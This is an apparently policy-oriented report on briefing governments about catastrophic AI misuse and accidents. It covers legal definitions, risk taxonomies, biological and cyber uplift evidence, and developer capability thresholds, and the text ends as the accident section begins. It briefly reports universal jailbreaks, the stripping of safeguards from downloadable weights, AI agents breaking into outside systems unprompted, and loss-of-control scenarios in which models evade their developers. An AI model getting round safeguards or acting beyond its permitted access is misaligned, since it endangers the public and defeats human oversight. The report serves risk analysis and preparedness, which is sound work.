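# Briefing governments on catastrophic outcomes from AI misuse and accidents

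## What governments are briefed on, and by whom

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will help cause an event with mass casualties or comparable damage to a society. The cause may be misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do harm, or an accident, in which an AI system fails or people deploy it badly without intending harm. In the extreme kind of accident, called loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with great difficulty or not at all. No such catastrophe has happened yet, and there is no close precedent for one, so ministers, legislators and civil servants depend on officials and outside experts to brief them on what could happen and help them decide how far to prepare.

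Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, uses the term for models and systems that perform many kinds of task, from writing software to acting on a computer. Developers build these models by deep learning, in which a network of simple connected units processes very large amounts of data and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Copying costs almost nothing, even for a leading system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

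"Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), frontier systems in May 2026 could query large bodies of text, write and debug software, and help users plan multi-step scientific or operational tasks, though their performance was uneven. These abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a system that helps a defender find a software weakness can also help an attacker exploit it.

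The subject reached heads of government in 2023. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed AI's potential for "catastrophic" harm, according to *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Leaders at Bletchley also mandated the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It was published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and India.

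### Kinds of briefing

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it should be ready for. In the UK, a lead department for each risk assesses possible scenarios and rates their likelihood and impact. Planners use the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of a fuller internal assessment and is intended for risk and resilience practitioners, including businesses and voluntary organisations. A minister and a local emergency planner may therefore be working from different documents.

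Congress ordered a comparable American document. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with sixteen named sets of officials, from the national security adviser to the Secretary of Transportation. Four congressional committees receive the report, which must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. RAND (2024), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, produced the first report. It was due by December 2023, but Pielke wrote in *Global Existential Risks*, a newsletter post of November 2024, that it had been published two weeks earlier. Later editions are due every ten years, which suits supervolcanoes and asteroids, which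 RAND also assessed, better than it suits AI.

Scientific assessments gather published research for officials who have no time to read it. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, which had guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. Think tanks do recommend policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page booklet for policymakers that condenses *Converging Risks*, a much longer report based partly on workshops with over 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, paid for the longer report and the workshops. *Converging Risks* discloses this and states that the views are its writers' own, but officials who read either document should know who funded the work.

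Foresight scenarios describe several possible futures so that officials can test a policy against each. The UK government has published five for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. In the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, a speaker presenting them hopes that departments will use them as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning. The scenarios are meant for civil servants who write policy and give emergency planners little information about whom to contact.

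Companies have recently begun briefing governments too. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. A government that relies on these summaries first hears about a risk from the company that creates it, though SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

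Other briefings are spoken. In a legislative hearing, members question witnesses after or during their testimony, usually in public. In a private meeting, an expert or a company can speak to a minister or a few legislators. Legislators can also cite hearing testimony in the laws they write. California's SB 53 includes a finding that testimony at the legislature's hearings reflected advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk.

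A tabletop exercise is a form of briefing in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, playing the decision-makers as it unfolds. It can expose a gap in a plan that looked complete on paper. British lead departments must test their emergency plans, for instance through regular exercises, and the United States has a national exercise programme to test its preparedness goal and related plans.

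### What counts as a catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the 2022 statute behind the American assessment, defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money. The act also defines a less severe category, "catastrophic incident", as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area" and may exceed what state and local authorities can handle. The definitions do not name AI, but it is covered by a list of examples that ends with "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which correspond to misuse and accidents.

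Congress narrowed the wording before enacting it. ProPublica's page on the original bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), has a summary that refers to events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation, but the enacted text lacks "destroy". A collapse of civilisation that left survivors would therefore count in American law as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Many researchers define existential catastrophe differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, calls any catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it, and its examples include a permanent dystopia.

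California's legislators chose figures. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. A frontier model, for this purpose, is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever it turns out to be able to do. The model must also have acted in one of these ways:

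- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. The last exclusion is a test of uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with other available tools.

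The casualty threshold changed during drafting. It was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the figure as more than 50. The dollar threshold stayed at $1 billion from the earlier version to the final law.

The 1995 Tokyo subway attack shows how far apart the two statutes are. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison that killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. If a frontier model had supplied expert help with the weapon, the attack would have exceeded California's casualty threshold more than a hundred times over. It might have qualified as a catastrophic incident in federal law, but it did not set back human civilisation at the global scale. It would also fall far short of the bar that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling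 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts from earlier work, where "catastrophic" suggests several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An adviser who tells a minister that a risk is catastrophic without defining the term could therefore mean anything from 51 serious injuries upward.

In June 2024, CNAS urged companies, officials and journalists to stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. It ranked crises by who can cope with them. Local authorities respond to emergencies and regional ones to disasters. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first either cannot manage it or manage it badly. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

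CNAS gave practical reasons. Experts disagree sharply about existential risk, and their dispute gets most of the press attention. Harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, also get a large share of attention, so officials can overlook AI-related versions of events that the US government already treats as priorities: biological attack, financial meltdown and nuclear escalation. CNAS also judged these catastrophes less speculative than existential ones, and the capabilities behind them closer to being available.

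The advice to distinguish catastrophic from existential risk is sound whatever one thinks of extinction. An official who doubts that AI could end humanity may still fund defences against an AI-assisted pathogen, but may reject both concerns if a briefing merges them. The judgement about timing is more likely to become outdated. In 2024 CNAS wrote that deep-learning systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least in obvious ways. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported, several developers had released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. People often discuss loss of control as an existential risk, but a model that evades its developer and contributes to 51 serious injuries meets California's definition of a catastrophe, so a briefing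 on loss of control has to state which size of event it is about.

### Three ways of sorting the outcomes

In the International Report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds to misuse and includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions correspond to accidents and range from unreliable outputs to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide spread of AI through society rather than from a single act or failure. The 2026 edition's examples are disruption of the labour market and the erosion of people's ability to make their own choices. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a cyberattack that the International Report classes as malicious use can be a systemic risk under the Act.

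In 2023, when few accounts for a general audience existed, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the risks by cause into four categories: malicious use (intention), AI race (competitive pressure), organisational risks (accidents inside a complex organisation) and rogue AIs (the difficulty of controlling the AI itself). The scheme adds the setting in which developers work. For example, "AI race" covers a company that skips a safety test because a rival is about to release a model, whereas the International Report has no risk category for that pressure.

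The Federation of American Scientists borrowed its framework from national security, where analysts commonly write

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology, institutions or infrastructure that let a threat through, and consequence is the harm that follows. Risk is the product of these three factors, so a government can lower it by reducing any one of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group attempts an attack. If the attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding and success would kill 60 people, the expected toll is 0.1 × 0.2 × 60, or 1.2 deaths a year, and halving any of the three numbers halves it. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally. The factors are not independent, since attackers adapt to defences and a measure that protects one target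 can raise the threat to another.

None of these schemes is the correct one. Chin compared more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Chin proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human or an AI was the source. This is more precise, but probably too much to explain in a ten-minute meeting.

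### One stolen model, several owners

Applying all three schemes to one hypothetical incident shows how they differ in practice. In this incident, a criminal group breaks into a developer's network, copies the weights of an unreleased model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack an electricity company's control systems. Power fails across a region and 60 people die.

The International Report's scheme classes this case as malicious use, under cyberattacks. It has no heading for the theft, which doesn't count as a malfunction because malfunctions are failures of AI systems and here the model did what its users wanted. An official using this scheme will look at the attackers and the defence of the grid.

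Hendrycks and colleagues would divide the incident between two categories. The attack is malicious use, but they list the theft of a model under organisational risks, beside accidental leaks. Theft is deliberate, but it fits a category they label accidental because, on the developer's side, a company with a weak safety culture failed to protect something dangerous. If the company had neglected security to keep up with competitors, the incident would also fall under the AI race. They propose different remedies for each category, including legal liability and restricted access for malicious use, and audits and state-of-the-art information security for organisational risks.

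In the Federation's terms, the group and its new tool are the threat, the electricity company's weak systems are the vulnerability, and the blackout and deaths are the consequence. The developer's poor security is harder to classify, because it was a vulnerability on the day of the theft but became part of the threat once the weights were gone. The Federation acknowledges that threats and vulnerabilities can be hard to tell apart, and the case shows why its formula is better for finding places to intervene than for calculating a figure.

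On a plain reading of SB 53, the blackout falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, even though the toll exceeds 50. The law counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and criminals directed this one. The blackout is still a "critical safety incident", because someone took model weights and people died as a result, so the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The clause on stolen weights does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

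How an emergency is categorised also determines who in government must act. The Federation's booklet notes that many institutions cover particular sectors or policy areas, while AI risks cut across them. The UK Government sets out who is responsible for 46 types of emergency in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023. In England, the department responsible for an attack with a stolen AI model would depend on how officials described the attack.

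| Description of the incident | Department that leads the response |
|---|---|
| Disruption of electricity supply | Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Disruption of banking and payments | Treasury |
| Disruption of telecommunications | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Deliberate release of a biological or chemical agent | Home Office |
| The same, in the water supply | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
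| Accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory | Health and Social Care |
| Theft of a model's weights | No entry |
| AI system beyond human control | No entry |

For critical services, the list assigns the lead department by the service affected, so a cyberattack and a software failure that cause the same blackout have the same lead. For pathogens, the lead depends on whether the release was misuse or an accident. The Home Office leads if someone released the agent on purpose, and the health department leads if it escaped from a laboratory. In the first hours of an outbreak, nobody may know which happened.

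The missing entries should be read with caution, because the government left a few risk types off the published list for national security reasons and the list predates the Bletchley summit. Responsibility for government and public sector cyber security has since moved from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as techUK reports in *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security*. Under the current rule, described in Markson's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, if no department clearly owns an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on which should lead and coordinates the response itself until someone confirms the choice.

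That rule covers response on the day. Preparation also needs a department in charge, and Parliament has had trouble finding one for loss of control. On 20 February 2026, two departments received written questions on the subject. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the risk register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, the British term for a long-term challenge as opposed to a discrete emergency. The questioner had asked the science department what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government. Answering for that department, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described research at the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing and research body, and up to £27 million of funding for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no coordinating mechanism.

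## Misuse scenarios: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks

Policymakers mostly hear about two kinds of misuse: attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on services that people depend on. In each scenario, an actor intends harm, gains a capability from AI, gets past the remaining barriers and causes harm, and then a government responds. A catastrophe requires every step before the harm, so strong evidence for one step does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

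AI developers use similar chains to decide what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they would exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Companies should then look for bottlenecks, the stages where help from AI would be necessary or a significant advantage, because help with a stage that attackers can already manage changes little.

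### The biological and chemical scenario

The most familiar scenario involves a person or small group with little scientific training who wants to kill many people. They use a model to learn methods, plan the work and diagnose failed steps, which once took an experienced colleague. They still have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, do the laboratory work by hand and release the agent so that it reaches people. A chemical agent harms only those who come into contact with it, so the toll depends on how much the attackers make and how well they spread it. An infectious agent can pass from person to person, so a small release could start an epidemic. Health services then have to detect the outbreak, treat the sick and slow the spread, perhaps for weeks before anyone knows the release was deliberate.

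In another version of this scenario, trained scientists or a state programme already have laboratories and want AI to provide rare specialist knowledge for a weapon that does not exist yet.

The misuse reported in 2026 seems to have come from trained users more than from novices. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, identified the users as several scientists and state-backed research groups. The headline refers to attempts to build weapons, but the article describes the work as potentially dangerous biological research, which can also serve medicine or defence. The case is therefore stronger evidence that trained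 people use AI for hazardous work than that any of them planned an attack.

### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers usually measure uplift against what the same people could do using the internet alone. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, provide the cheapest evidence, but they test only the model and not what a person can do with it. To measure that, researchers run human uplift studies, in which they randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare the results. Some studies test only written plans or computer tasks, while others have participants handle real cells and chemicals in a wet lab.

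For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts later that year. By late 2025, the best model scores were up to 60% higher than the experts', or about 61% in biology. On questions about why an experiment had failed, they were almost 90% higher.

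The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those using the internet alone. A briefing should explain that odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would mean that about one in three did so with AI. If half succeeded without AI, 82% would succeed with it.

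Other researchers have found similar results in computer-based studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The LLMs often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

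Laboratory evidence was much more limited until 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lists the human studies since 2023. One, from 2024, had 15 teams play attackers and found no significant uplift. Two early laboratory studies had only eight and ten participants, too few to settle the question.

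### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, they randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that developers use to stop dangerous answers.

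Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

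The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

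The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had also predicted rates far higher than the actual ones. The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A very large effect still looks unlikely for the people and models in this trial.

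The study's other limits could make its result overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, so a participant who succeeded was still far from able to run such a project alone. But the participants were new to using AI in a laboratory, and developers have released several generations of models since the mid-2025 ones used in the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

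### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

A benchmark question already describes the problem, often in the words of an expert who knows which details matter. A novice in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants could not reliably spot the errors. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to hold the equipment.

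An improvement at one stage is also hard to detect in the share of people who complete every stage. Suppose novices using the internet succeed at three independent stages 55%, 20% and 60% of the time, so that 6.6% complete all three. If AI raises the first rate to 69%, roughly the gain the trial found in cell culture, the share who complete all three rises only to 8.3%, or about one more person in a group of 76.

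It is unclear whether practice with a model closes the gap. The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture. The institute's finding could also reflect motivation, since keen participants may ask more questions and work harder. A minister can accept that models beat experts on written questions and still doubt that they turn novices into competent virologists. Public laboratory trials have studied novices, so they do not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

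### What developers have decided

Large developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document for a new model, rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests, though the company thinks two of those may be too easy to be informative. OpenAI was deliberately cautious and counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, because the model might have known the answers. On one test of hands-on knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the warning level of 80%. The High rating is therefore a decision to apply safeguards,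 and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change it. The company also uses its biology tests to assess chemistry, so the rating provides little separate evidence about chemical weapons.

Astra did not reach "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process on its own. It fell short on all four current tests for that level, in which models predict the results of biological experiments.

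Also in September, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then the company had reworded the higher threshold, a change it calls a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

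Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.2, released in November, below the higher threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic adds protections before a model crosses the higher threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels tied to how far AI has eased particular bottlenecks. These would suit governments too, because a model described as "not over the threshold" may be nowhere near it, or its developer may barely be able to tell which side of it the model is on.

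A model's safeguards are one barrier to misuse. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. When Fable 5 launched in June, it passed certain risky requests to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The filters also caught harmless questions about health and education. In August, Anthropic changed them so that about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

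Safeguards can fail through error or attack. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. This was a failure of control, but it isn't evidence that any contractor sought a weapon. The AI Security Institute has found "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested. They are getting harder to find. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find one in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. But if anyone can download a model's weights, users can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer can't repair them afterwards.

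### Would materials and skill stop an attacker?

The best sceptical argument is that information was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own production site, yet its Tokyo attack killed far fewer people than it could have. An attacker still has to acquire materials, master manual techniques and produce something that works outside the laboratory. The Hong trial supports this view, since about 94% of participants failed the core tasks even when given a laboratory and materials.

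The reply is that some practical barriers also depend on knowledge. An experienced colleague can help work out why an experiment failed, for example, and this is the task on which models outperform experts by the most in the AI Security Institute's tests. Models may also help people evade suppliers' checks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, tested a version of Astra without refusals on evading this screening. OpenAI reports that the model produced the first answer to earn full marks, although SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the plan would work efficiently or reliably.

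The sceptics have the better evidence on novices, at least for models from mid-2025. Their argument is weaker for trained teams, who already have the manual skills and equipment. A government briefed only on novices may therefore prepare for the less capable attackers.

### The cyber scenario

A catastrophic cyberattack might start with a criminal group seeking a ransom or a state trying to disrupt a rival. The attackers use AI to find a weakness in software and turn it into an exploit, a working method of breaking in. They still have to get past other defences, avoid detection and reach systems whose failure would hurt people. The harm comes when people lose electricity, water, hospital care or the ability to make payments. Operators respond by isolating the affected machines, restoring them from backups and running what they can by hand.

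AI reduces the skill needed to carry out cyberattacks. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By the third quarter of 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and that year a model completed a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. The length of task that models could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

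Later results are much stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, having rated earlier models only High. A month later it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra needs "the right tools and access" to do this.

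The clearest evidence on speed comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of widely used software and told it to break in, without offering any ideas. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. Within 12 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges. Breaking into a browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

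Costs are falling too. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Multi-stage attacks, on which models struggled in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, are becoming feasible. Astra solved nine of ten at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in November the model scored 76.3% on a benchmark, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' scores come from different tasks and do not show which model is stronger.

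Some of these numbers overstate Astra's ability. It scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model may have remembered some of them from training. In one case it could not exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it recalled. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with every protective measure in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Officials who are told that a model is "Critical" should also be told about these limits.

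Companies also grade capabilities differently. Google DeepMind (2025) has its own critical capability levels and in April 2026 added lower "tracked" levels in some fields. ConductAtlas recorded that the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, reached an alert level for cyber but not the critical one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among member companies on core cyber thresholds, but they do not yet share definitions, so "critical" can mean different things at different developers.

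Attackers already use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had breached a few of them. A 2026 incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards tightened its controls on training and testing. When AI agents break into outside systems unprompted, the break-ins are accidents rather than misuse, but they require the same skills as deliberate attacks.

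### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Defenders can use every one of these abilities. A company can search its own code before release, with full access and no need to hide, and one fix can protect every customer. After the tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Developers also give defenders a head start. In June Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It has also extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The sceptic concludes that AI will improve software security faster than it strengthens attackers.

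That could well be true for a large software company. But a hospital or water utility benefits from a repair only once somebody installs it, and it may run old equipment that no one can update without shutting it down. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. The browser benchmark on which Astra scored 100% tests this kind of attack by giving the model a description of the flaw and its repair and requiring it to produce an attack on the old version. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on flaws it could not have seen in training.

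Defenders' head start may also be short. The AI Security Institute cites external estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and it finds safeguards outside biology much easier to defeat. If the gap has held since 2025, defenders have some months to fix the flaws that restricted models find before similar tools become widely available. The advantage therefore depends more on how quickly the slowest essential services can fix flaws than on who finds them first. Governments can influence that speed through funding, standards and emergency support.

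### From a breach to a catastrophe

Most breaches end in stolen data or a ransom demand. To kill many people, attackers would first have to move from office computers to the systems that control physical equipment, which operators often keep separate. The attackers would then have to cause a failure that staff could not quickly reverse. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually.

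The failure would also have to spread. This could happen if many operators relied on the same software or supplier, or if the attackers hit several at once. AI could help attackers do the latter, because agents can work on many targets in parallel while skilled people are scarce. Services that depend on the failed one would then fail too. Without electricity, mobile masts and water pumps run on backup power, hospitals use up their fuel, and shops cannot take card payments. Deaths would mount if repairs took longer than those reserves lasted. The Federation of American Scientists says that AI may also shorten the time available for a response, leaving operators less chance to isolate a failure.

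A cyberattack could cause economic catastrophe in fewer steps than mass deaths. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which did not involve AI, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and a US government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. That is ten times California's threshold for a catastrophic loss, though much of it was lost business rather than property damage. No cyberattack has caused mass deaths, and a model's success at breaking into a browser is weak evidence of how long a region could go without power.

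### How well evidenced each step is

For cyberattacks, the evidence is strongest on what AI can do and weakest on whether a breach would cause mass casualties. For biological weapons, the scale of the possible harm is easier to establish, since natural pandemics have killed millions, but it is uncertain whether AI would enable an attacker to cause harm on that scale.

| Step | Biological or chemical attack | Cyberattack |
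|---|---|---|
| Actor and intent | Moderate: Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass casualties, but such groups are rare | Strong for theft and disruption, weak for mass killing |
| Capability gained from AI | Strong for knowledge and planning, weak for novices' laboratory work, untested in public trials for experts | Strong: models find unknown flaws and build working attacks in tests |
| Remaining barriers | Moderate: one large trial, with mid-2025 models and materials supplied | Moderate: fully hardened targets held, but many essential services have weaker protection |
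| Harm | Strong for the scale of natural epidemics, weak for any AI-assisted attack | Strong for economic damage, weak for mass deaths |
| Response | Weak | Moderate for short outages, weak for long ones across several services |

Governments have little evidence about which policies would prevent AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The experts showed little optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds. They preferred voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks to mandatory audits or government restrictions. According to Anthropic, the US government later placed export controls on one model, Mythos 5, and then lifted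 them. The survey and the export controls both concern prevention, so health and energy ministers cannot use them to judge how well an emergency plan would work once an attack had begun.

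## Accident scenarios: system failures, military escalation and loss of control

During a regional blackout, hospitals use up their generator fuel equally fast whether the cause was a break-in at a control room or an error in the software that runs the grid. But an accident has no attacker whose aims can be analyzed, so a briefing on one has to explain what fails first, what lets the failure spread, and where people could still intervene.

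### Failures in infrastructure and finance

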